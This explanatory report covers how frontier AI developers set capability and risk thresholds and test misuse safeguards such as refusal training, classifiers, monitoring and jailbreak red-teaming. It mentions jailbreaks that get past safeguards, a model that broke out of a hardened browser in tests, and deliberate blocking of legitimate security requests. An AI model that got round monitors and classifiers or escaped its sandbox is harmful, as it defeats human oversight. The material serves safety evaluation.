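# Testing Whether Safeguards Keep AI Models Below Severe-Risk Thresholds

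## What capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safeguards are

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. Many have published the rules they follow, known as frontier safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compares twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In all twelve, the company promises measures against misuse, and in nine it also names dangerous levels of ability in advance.

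A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model can still release the model. The company acknowledges that the model could do harm but argues that its protective measures, or safeguards, keep the remaining risk low enough, and someone then has to check that argument.

### Two questions about one assistant

Suppose that an AI assistant on a public website knows enough biology to help a novice towards a biological weapon. Assessors use a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether the model can give that help, and a safeguard evaluation to find out whether the risk stays acceptable once the safeguards are on.

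In a capability evaluation for biology, testers may ask the model difficult laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt relevant tasks with the model's help, to see what difference it makes. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm above what it would be without the model. METR lists both kinds of evaluation among those that developers have run.

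The tester wants to see everything the model can do, so the safeguards have to come off. An assistant that declines to discuss pathogens has shown nothing about how much it knows. The model without its safeguards is the pre-mitigation model. One way to get close to it is a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, which Anthropic used for a test of simulated influence operations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

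The post-mitigation model is the same model with its safeguards on, the version the public will use. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards, as an attacker would. They record how often each one works and how much effort it took to find.

Some published results come from models tested with only some of their safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on a model that had been trained to refuse harmful requests but lacked the separate filters that OpenAI runs in production. OpenAI notes that such a test measures only one layer of protection. The results don't show how the model behaves without safeguards or how the full product behaves, so readers of a system card should check which configuration produced each number.

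### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Developers word their biological thresholds differently. The table gives four, as METR recorded them in December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Developer and level | Who gets the help | Towards what | Compared with what |
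|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them | No baseline in the definition |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
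| Microsoft, High | People of medium skill, or experts | A known threat for the former, a novel one for the latter | No baseline in the definition |

The assistant in the running case would plausibly cross all four thresholds, but an assessor could not confirm this from the wording alone, because the answer depends largely on how they interpret "significantly" and "meaningful" in the original texts. The names also change. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 uses CB-1 for help with weapons that already exist and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

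Some wordings blur the distinction between capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft's "Low" level covers a model that does not respond to queries about CBRN attacks. Read literally, that definition would include a model with deep knowledge and good refusal training, even though refusing is a safeguard and doesn't change what the model knows. Elsewhere in its framework, Microsoft commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities, which should prevent that reading in practice.

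A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which the risk is not acceptable. The risk depends on how many people might try to misuse the assistant, how many would get past the safeguards, how many of those would succeed and how much damage they would do. The assistant could therefore remain above its capability threshold for years while the risk stayed under the limit. The risk could also jump without any change to the model, for example if someone published a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

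The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024 around the AI summit in Seoul, are the closest thing to a shared rule on thresholds and safeguards. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more have joined since. In the text, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company commits to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". If a model reaches a threshold, the company may develop it further and deploy it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risks are those that remain once safeguards are in place. If no safeguard can bring them low enough, the signatories promise not to develop or deploy the model.

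The commitments are voluntary, and the companies themselves assess the residual risk. The text also lets a company base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. Most companies have therefore written fairly specific capability thresholds and left the risk threshold vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized" for risks, and Anthropic's policy uses "acceptable levels". Neither phrase includes a number. The next section covers how to write a testable limit.

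### Kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, classifies measures against biological misuse in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company combined several of these measures.

- Refusal training: the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers to bad requests, so that it declines to help with a weapon. The knowledge stays inside the model, and more training can undo the refusals.
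- Input and output classifiers: separate models score what the user types and what the assistant writes, in real time, and block the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and plainly permissible use.
- Identity checks: users prove who they are before they can reach certain abilities.
- Monitoring: people and automated systems review usage over time and look for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic's offline monitors can be more accurate than its real-time classifiers because they need not be fast, but they cannot step in right away.
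- Account bans: the developer cuts off users whom monitoring has caught. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use could support biological weapons development.
- Tiered access: vetted users get abilities that the developer withholds from the general public. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking their legitimacy, their security and their record of keeping to its rules.
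- Patching: when someone reports a jailbreak, the developer generates many variants of it and retrains the classifiers to catch them. Anthropic aims to do this within days to weeks, and pays outsiders for reports.

Developers layer these measures because each one sometimes fails. A user who gets past the refusals still faces the classifiers, and one who gets past both leaves a record for the monitors. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that the benefit of layering depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose refusals and classifiers each miss one harmful request in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one request in a hundred gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both layers, one in ten still does. Testers cannot distinguish these cases by testing each layer alone, so they have to attack all the layers together.

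A few measures fit this scheme less well. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which, if it works, changes the answer to the first question as well as the second. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. This may stop an attacker the assistant has already helped, but AI developers don't run those checks. All the safeguards around the assistant also depend on keeping the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from being stolen, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 package therefore included more than 100 security controls alongside the measures against misuse.

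Safeguards can also produce false positives, which are legitimate requests that they block. A classifier that blocked every question about viruses would do well in a safeguard test but make the assistant useless to a vaccine researcher. Developers openly trade off false positives against security. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity while it worked on reducing false positives.

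### How safeguards came to decide releases

Until May 2025, Anthropic had released every model under its baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which requires safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Tests had not shown that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. But Anthropic found it clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some of the outside experts who tested it said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before. Anthropic therefore concluded that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. As the company explained at the launch, its policy at the time was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not determine that the model was sufficiently far below it.

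OpenAI reached the same position two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, a version of the company's assistant that can browse and run programs for a user, was the first product OpenAI classed as High in biological risk. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and called the rating precautionary. It later treated gpt-5-thinking the same way, in nearly the same words.

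In both cases the capability evaluation was inconclusive. Once a developer can no longer rule out a capability, it has to show that its safeguards hold or keep the model back. The dates therefore mark when the companies stopped being confident that their models lacked the capability, which may not be close to when the models gained it.

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. By 9 July, it was treating all three models of a new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out the next level up, Critical, for its coming model Astra.

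On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at this level even during development, and the company delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened them. It then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A later section examines the evidence for that judgement.

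Later releases have followed the same pattern. On 22 September Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it under the biological safeguards it already used for other models. In early November OpenAI gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and offered it to a small group of vetted customers (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, has one part on capabilities and another on safeguards.

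A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, from research to public release, and requires a safety review before the next stage. OpenAI was holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January for similar reasons.

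### The order of an assessment

The Seoul commitments contain most of the steps below, though not in this exact order. For a model that may reach a level like OpenAI's Critical, the work has to start during development, because the model could do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. For the assistant in the running case, an assessor would proceed like this:

1. Write a threat model: who might want the weapon, by what route they might get it and with what resources.
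2. Fix the capability threshold and the risk threshold before the results come in, so that nobody can move them to fit.
3. Test the pre-mitigation model. If it falls clearly short of the capability threshold, the ordinary protections will do. If it crosses the threshold, or if the tests cannot settle the matter, carry on.
4. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and in which version of the product.
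5. Attack the safeguards, one layer at a time and then all together.
6. Turn the results into an estimate of residual risk and compare it with the risk threshold.
7. Decide whether to release the model, release it to fewer people, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or hold it back.
8. After release, watch for new jailbreaks and new kinds of misuse, and return to the earlier steps when the old results no longer describe the product.

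## Writing a risk threshold that a test can answer

If a developer promises to keep the risk of severe harm "acceptable," no assessor can check whether it has kept that promise. Two people could agree about every test result for the public assistant and still disagree about whether an attack that kills forty people is severe, or whether a one-in-a-million chance of such an attack is acceptable. The person or organization applying these terms has to decide what they mean, and at release that is usually the company that wants to sell the model.

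Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked at how well the published frameworks avoid this. The team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two more checked it for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring text on every criterion would have reached 54%.

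All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. On one part of this criterion, describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, Meta scored 75%. But no company scored above 10% for combining the severity of a harm with its probability, and hardly any explained how they had chosen their tolerance.

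The scores have some weaknesses. They cover only what companies publish, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of the study's authors, and SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, which belongs to the Emirati company G42. The team also scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before its February 2026 rewrite. The finding about probability is more reliable than the overall rankings, because checking whether a document contains a probability takes little judgement.

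### What the threshold has to specify

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed how regulators in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries write their limits. An AI developer has to make most of the same choices:

- The harm: deaths, injuries and financial losses are the easiest to count. A developer can instead name an event on the way to harm, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon. The chance of that event is usually easier to estimate, but it's harder to say how high it may go, because the event could lead to no deaths or to a great many.
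- Its size: for example, 1,000 deaths or more from a single attack.
- Its likelihood: a probability, or a range that the developer has fixed in advance.
- The period: aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A twelve-month limit would suit a company's planning, but a weapon can take several years to build. The threshold should therefore count the help that the assistant gives during the year, whenever the attack comes.
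- The baseline: the situation with which the assessor compares the world that contains the model.

The developer also has to decide which places and causes count. An assistant on a public website can contribute to harm anywhere, so the limit should probably cover the whole world. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, under which a harm counts if it would not have happened without the model. That test alone would include a huge number of remote effects, so they suggest that the rule could be limited to direct harms. It would then cover an attack by a malicious user but not the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

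OpenAI's framework is a useful text to practise on. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, severe harm means "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This settles the kind of harm and, roughly, its size. It contains no likelihood, so an assessor who put the remaining risk at 1 in 50 and another who put it at 1 in 5 million could not tell from the definition which result was a pass. A fuller version for the assistant might read:

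> Offering the assistant to the public for twelve months, with its safeguards on, must not add more than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a biological attack that kills or gravely injures 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world, compared with the chance if attackers had only the tools available on 1 January 2026.

The figures are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, and 1 in 1,000 is a far higher risk than other industries allow. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. But a critic can now object to a particular number or date and propose another. An assessor can also work out which estimates are needed, even though no single safeguard test will produce the final probability.

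### Capability, outcome and risk thresholds

A quantitative risk threshold specifies both a harm and its probability. Most developers rely on capability thresholds instead, and a few have published outcome-based thresholds, which describe the harm they want to prevent without giving its probability.

| Kind | Example | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can help someone with a basic technical background to make a biological weapon | Testing the model directly, before release | Knowing how likely harm is, or how strong the safeguards must be |
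| Outcome-based threshold | xAI: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Public debate about which harms matter | Deciding on a release, since almost any model has some chance of contributing |
| Quantitative risk threshold | US aviation: failures that prevent safe flight and landing, at most once in a billion flight-hours | Comparing different dangers on one scale and judging whether safeguards are sufficient | Producing an estimate that anyone should trust |

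Capability thresholds became popular because a developer can run the tests itself and get an answer within weeks. But the tests cover only one part of the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that capability tests show whether an ability exists, but not how likely or how harmful its misuse would be. They also consider "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities with their possible real-world effects.

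Outcome-based thresholds fill part of that gap, but they differ widely in scale. California's law SB 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would exceed both California's figure and xAI's but fall short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition. The word "plausibly" in SB 53 also leaves the likelihood as open as "acceptable" did.

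Some governments also base thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues would use this measure only to pick out models for closer inspection, because it is an even rougher guide to risk than capability is.

### Using one threshold to set another

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies start with a risk threshold and use it to work out where the capability threshold should go. They give three steps:

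1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the routes from the AI system's abilities, through the people who might misuse them, to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

Here is an example for the assistant, with invented numbers. The limit is an added 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack with at least 1,000 victims. Suppose five groups a year would seriously try to build a weapon with the assistant's help, and one working weapon in ten would lead to an attack on that scale. Without safeguards, the assistant would reach the limit if it raised each group's chance of building a working weapon by 0.2 percentage points, since 5 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.001.

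No trial with a few hundred novices could detect a difference this small. The developer would have to choose a stand-in, such as whether novices with the model can complete a laboratory task that novices without it nearly always fail. That choice is still a matter of judgement, but the threshold now has a stated reason. Someone who expects fifty attempts a year rather than five can see that the permitted uplift should be a tenth as large.

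The precedent comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has safety goals for the risk that reactors pose to the public and uses them to judge whether all plants need a new protective measure. If so, the plants have to meet that specific requirement. Koessler and colleagues note that this indirect use is less common than having a company estimate the risk of a particular activity and compare it with the limit.

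The nuclear case supports the proposal's structure better than its numbers. As Jackson and colleagues point out, risk assessment for reactors assumes that engineers can list most of the ways the system might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model. Koessler and colleagues accept this weakness and recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to inform their capability thresholds but not to dictate them. Release decisions would still rest mainly on capability thresholds.

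Even in this supporting role, a number fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to change its threshold later. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", as both Stelling and colleagues and *Silent Revision* (2026) record. *Silent Revision*, a study of changes to developers' frameworks, also found that one company had changed its response to a "high" risk result from withholding the model to deploying it with mitigations. The company listed this change in its changelog. There may be good reasons for such revisions, but if a company never stated the level of risk it accepts, an outsider can't tell whether that level has gone up.

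### Why expected harm is not enough

It is tempting to reduce a risk to one figure by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. Consider two risks:

- A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.
- A 1-in-100 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.

A limit of ten expected deaths a year treats a smaller, more likely disaster and a larger, less likely one as equally bad if their expected deaths are the same. Many people would disagree, because a society can recover from some disasters much more easily than from others. For example, an attack that kills 10,000 people may overwhelm hospitals that could have coped with 1,000 deaths. Others would say that the two risks are equally bad because every death counts the same. Anyone who sets a threshold using only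 an expected value adopts this second view, possibly without noticing.

Regulators often deal with this by setting several pairs of size and likelihood. The Dutch nuclear authority's rule allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. A government that accepted the 1-in-100 chance of 1,000 deaths and then applied the Dutch rule's ratio would allow only a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, so the first of the two risks above would be ten times too high.

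The draft threshold for the assistant has a related flaw. Its only cutoff is 1,000 victims, so it treats an attack with 1,000 victims the same as an epidemic with a million. A second, much stricter limit for the larger event would fix this.

### Ten developers under one limit

Suppose ten developers each offer an assistant that adds just under 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a major attack, so each complies with the limit. If the risks are separate, for instance because each assistant attracts different attackers, the ten together add almost 1 in 100, nearly ten times the limit.

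The fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it has to be, as Koessler and colleagues observe. For American rocket launches, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined, about the same total.

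The aviation regulator could do this because it knew how many dangers it was dividing the total between. An AI company doesn't know how many rivals will release similar models next year or how much risk each will add. Only a government, or a body that all the developers recognise, could set a total and divide it among them. A single company faces the same difficulty if it offers several models, each with biological and cyber risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that frameworks tend to treat each risk separately and often don't address whether the combination is acceptable.

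However, simple addition can overstate the total. If the ten assistants are interchangeable, an attacker needs only one, so the tenth may add very little to what the first nine made possible. The baseline determines whether a developer may count this overlap in its favor.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at the chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer it where AI worsens a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks. They would express it as an absolute increase because a percentage can mislead. For example, a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

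The difficulty is that the baseline can change. The table shows one unchanged assistant over two years, again with invented numbers. The baseline is whatever else is on the market at the time.

| Yearly chance of a major attack | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Without this assistant | 10 in 10,000 | 50 in 10,000 |
| With this assistant | 30 in 10,000 | 55 in 10,000 |
| Marginal risk | 20 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |

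With a limit of 10 in 10,000, the assistant fails in the first year and passes in the third, although nothing about it has improved. It passes because other companies have since released capable models, so attackers would lose less if this one disappeared. Over the same period, the total risk has nearly doubled.

There is a reasonable case for measuring risk this way. Withholding a model means giving up its benefits, and if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, it makes nobody safer. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues also cite a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That rule can hold total risk steady in transport because a new train often replaces an old one, but a new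 AI model usually adds to those already available, so total risk can still rise.

Several frameworks have clauses of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and that Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed the company to weigh its risk against that of competitors. In the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival developed a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

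If every developer uses such a clause, each can cite the others' models to argue that its own adds little risk. With ten interchangeable assistants on the market, removing any one would barely reduce the risk, so each has a marginal risk close to zero. The ten together may still have made an attack far more likely. Alaga and Chen, whose argument Ziosi and colleagues report, compare this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Koessler and colleagues add that a company might even count the models it expects competitors to release, and behave recklessly because it assumes its competitors will.

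Fixing the baseline at a specific date prevents this drift. OpenAI does something similar when it compares biological help with the tools available in 2021. But the comparison becomes harder to make each year. Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers use AI in ways that leave no trace, reliable data on attacks made without AI will become scarce. Trials in which some participants have no AI help may then be the only way to estimate the old baseline.

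Marginal risk matters most in arguments about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing these models with existing tools and proprietary models, but notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

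A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to work out what its own decision would change, but marginal risk should not be the only figure compared with a limit. It is safer to fix the baseline date, report the estimated total risk alongside the marginal risk, and require a new decision if either rises past a stated level.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and past data would barely cover the worst outcomes because they are rare. The relevant information is also divided between companies, which know how people use their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might want to attack. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate on. Ziosi and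 colleagues warn that a precise-looking number can hide these problems from the people who rely on it.

A limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. With this much uncertainty, a motivated analyst could probably find defensible assumptions that lead to a pass.

One reply is that a company that releases the assistant has accepted some chance of a catastrophe, whether or not anybody wrote down a number. A capability threshold also rests on a guess about the same probabilities, because someone had to decide that help for novices was dangerous enough to require safeguards. I think this reply justifies writing a risk threshold, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

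Koessler and colleagues suggest partial remedies for the incentive to estimate low. Regulators could check the estimates, and companies could bring in outside assessors and give each only one stage of the problem, so that no assessor controls the final figure. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the added chance that someone forms a workable plan, another the chance that they acquire the material, and others the later stages.

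Koessler and colleagues would let a breach of the limit trigger a response short of an automatic ban, such as further tests, notice to the board or a regulator's review. They expected companies to give risk thresholds more weight once estimates became more reliable. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no agreement on the best methods, so this condition has not been met.

A threshold can also specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 increase in the yearly chance of a major attack, and assessors conclude that the assistant adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200. The company could claim a pass by reporting only a convenient figure from the middle of that range. If the threshold requires the upper end of the range to stay below the limit, the same evidence does not show that the risk is low enough, and the company has to strengthen the safeguards, narrow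 the estimate or restrict the release.

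## Stating what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom

The draft threshold for the public assistant allows it to add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. An engineer training a classifier can't work from that figure, and neither can a tester trying to get past it. Both need to know which people the safeguards must stop, what those people might ask for and how much help would count as a failure.

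### The five steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and their safeguards. In UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the institute recommends that developers work in this order:

1. State the requirement. The developer turns a rule for users into a demand on the safeguards. If the usage policy forbids cyberattacks, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
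2. Write a safeguards plan. This is a list of the measures in the finished product. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the plan.
3. Document the evidence. The developer collects the results of red-team attacks, automated attacks and runs on fixed sets of prompts. Outsiders gather some of this evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
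4. Plan regular reassessment. New jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that worked on release day, so the developer commits to testing again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. UK AISI sees value in showing this to outsiders for criticism and publishing a redacted version.

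The full paper, UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025), comes with a template of questions for developers.

The developer writes the requirement in the first step and judges in the last step whether the safeguards meet it. If the requirement were only that safeguards must prevent users from making biological weapons, a developer could have a few volunteers ask the model ten blunt questions, see ten refusals and declare success.

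### Writing the requirement

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the five steps for an imaginary company. The attacker is a novice, defined as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route. Because a novice may carry on for months, a tester still needs to know how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

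A company should check whether this attacker matches the people covered by its own capability threshold. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covered people with an undergraduate science degree, who may know much more than this novice. Safeguards that stop the novice might not stop a biology graduate, who can use technical language to ask for one missing step and can recognise a wrong answer.

The company then uses its capability test results to narrow a broad danger, such as biological weapons, to a specific route. For the assistant, the route might be obtaining a known pathogen, growing it and releasing it. The company also has to either argue that the model doesn't add much risk by any other route or write a requirement for each of the others.

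Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would ask while trying to cause harm. Some real questions are too dangerous to circulate, so the experts may have to use stand-ins. If there are many routes to harm, as with malware, it is hard to cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest, though the developer needs evidence or expert judgement to support that assumption.

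Testing safeguards requires defining how much help counts as failure. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer would be without safeguards). Because the scale is relative to each model, an answer graded 0.5 from a very capable model may be more dangerous than one graded 1 from an older model.

The requirement must also specify which product versions it covers. A company may offer the same model with different safeguards on its website, through other companies' platforms and to vetted scientists, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report on each major configuration.

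A complete requirement for the assistant could read:

> The safeguards on the public website and mobile app, for free and paid accounts, must stop a novice from getting substantial help with making and releasing a known pathogen. The novice works alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt, including up to 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards. The novice can use anything on the internet, including published jailbreaks and other AI models. Before testing begins, experts will write 200 harmful requests, 40 for each of five stages of the route. An answer counts as substantial help if it scores at least 0.5, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. The safeguards fail if a tester with at least the novice's skill and resources gets substantial help with more than 10 requests in total,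 or more than 3 at any stage. They also fail if they block more than 2% of a matching set of legitimate biology questions.

Apart from the novice's experience, budget and two-week minimum, the figures are invented. Whether ten answers are few enough depends on the risk threshold, and an assessor needs a risk model to work that out. Each stage has its own limit because an attacker stuck at one stage needs help only with that stage.

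### A group with money and experts

Now suppose the company also wants to stop a well-funded group. Almost every part of the requirement changes (the group's figures are again invented).

| | Novice | Well-resourced group |
|---|---|---|
| People | One person with little or no relevant experience | Ten people, including trained biologists and a jailbreak specialist |
| Money | Less than $30,000 | $5 million |
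| Time | More than two weeks, with up to 100 hours on the safeguards | Two years, with several thousand hours on the safeguards |
| Route | A known pathogen | A known pathogen or a modified one |
| Harmful requests | Basic methods, planning and troubleshooting | Hard technical problems that would delay a specialist |
| Versions covered | Public website and app | Those, plus special access for vetted scientists |

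The 200 requests written for the novice would reveal little here, because the group's biologists already know most of the answers. The safeguards could block all 200 and still fail by letting through one answer that saves the group six months. The test also costs far more, because the red team has to include biologists and people who can spend months on jailbreaks. The company can no longer treat an identity check as a serious obstacle, since the group may recruit someone who can pass it honestly.

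A company can avoid this second requirement if the model adds little to what experts can already do. Anthropic relies on a similar distinction when it treats a model as having reached CB-1, which covers help with existing weapons, but not CB-2. The evidence then comes from capability tests rather than safeguard tests, and the company needs new evidence for each stronger model.

### The cost to legitimate users

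The sample requirement limits false positives because stricter safeguards usually block more legitimate requests. Suppose users send the assistant a million biology questions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The company makes its classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 of the 100 instead of 95 but blocks 5% of legitimate questions instead of 1%. Each day it stops four more harmful questions and about 40,000 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile if one of the four could lead to an epidemic, but the company should make the choice openly.

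The choice is especially awkward in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to distinguish four categories of use:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
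| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

A penetration tester breaks into a client's system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A tester's request to an AI model for help may look exactly like a criminal hacker's, because the difference lies in who is asking and whether the client agreed. Anthropic intends to refuse both requests until it can check those facts.

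The large fraction of blocks in the low-risk category comes from what Anthropic calls the "safety margin", which consists of requests that the company considers harmless or nearly so, and would prefer to allow, but blocks on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes near their boundary, so Anthropic moved the boundary into safe territory, and a request now has to look very clearly safe to get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If an assessor finds that the model won't scan a public website, they should therefore record this as a deliberate drawback of the design, not a malfunction.

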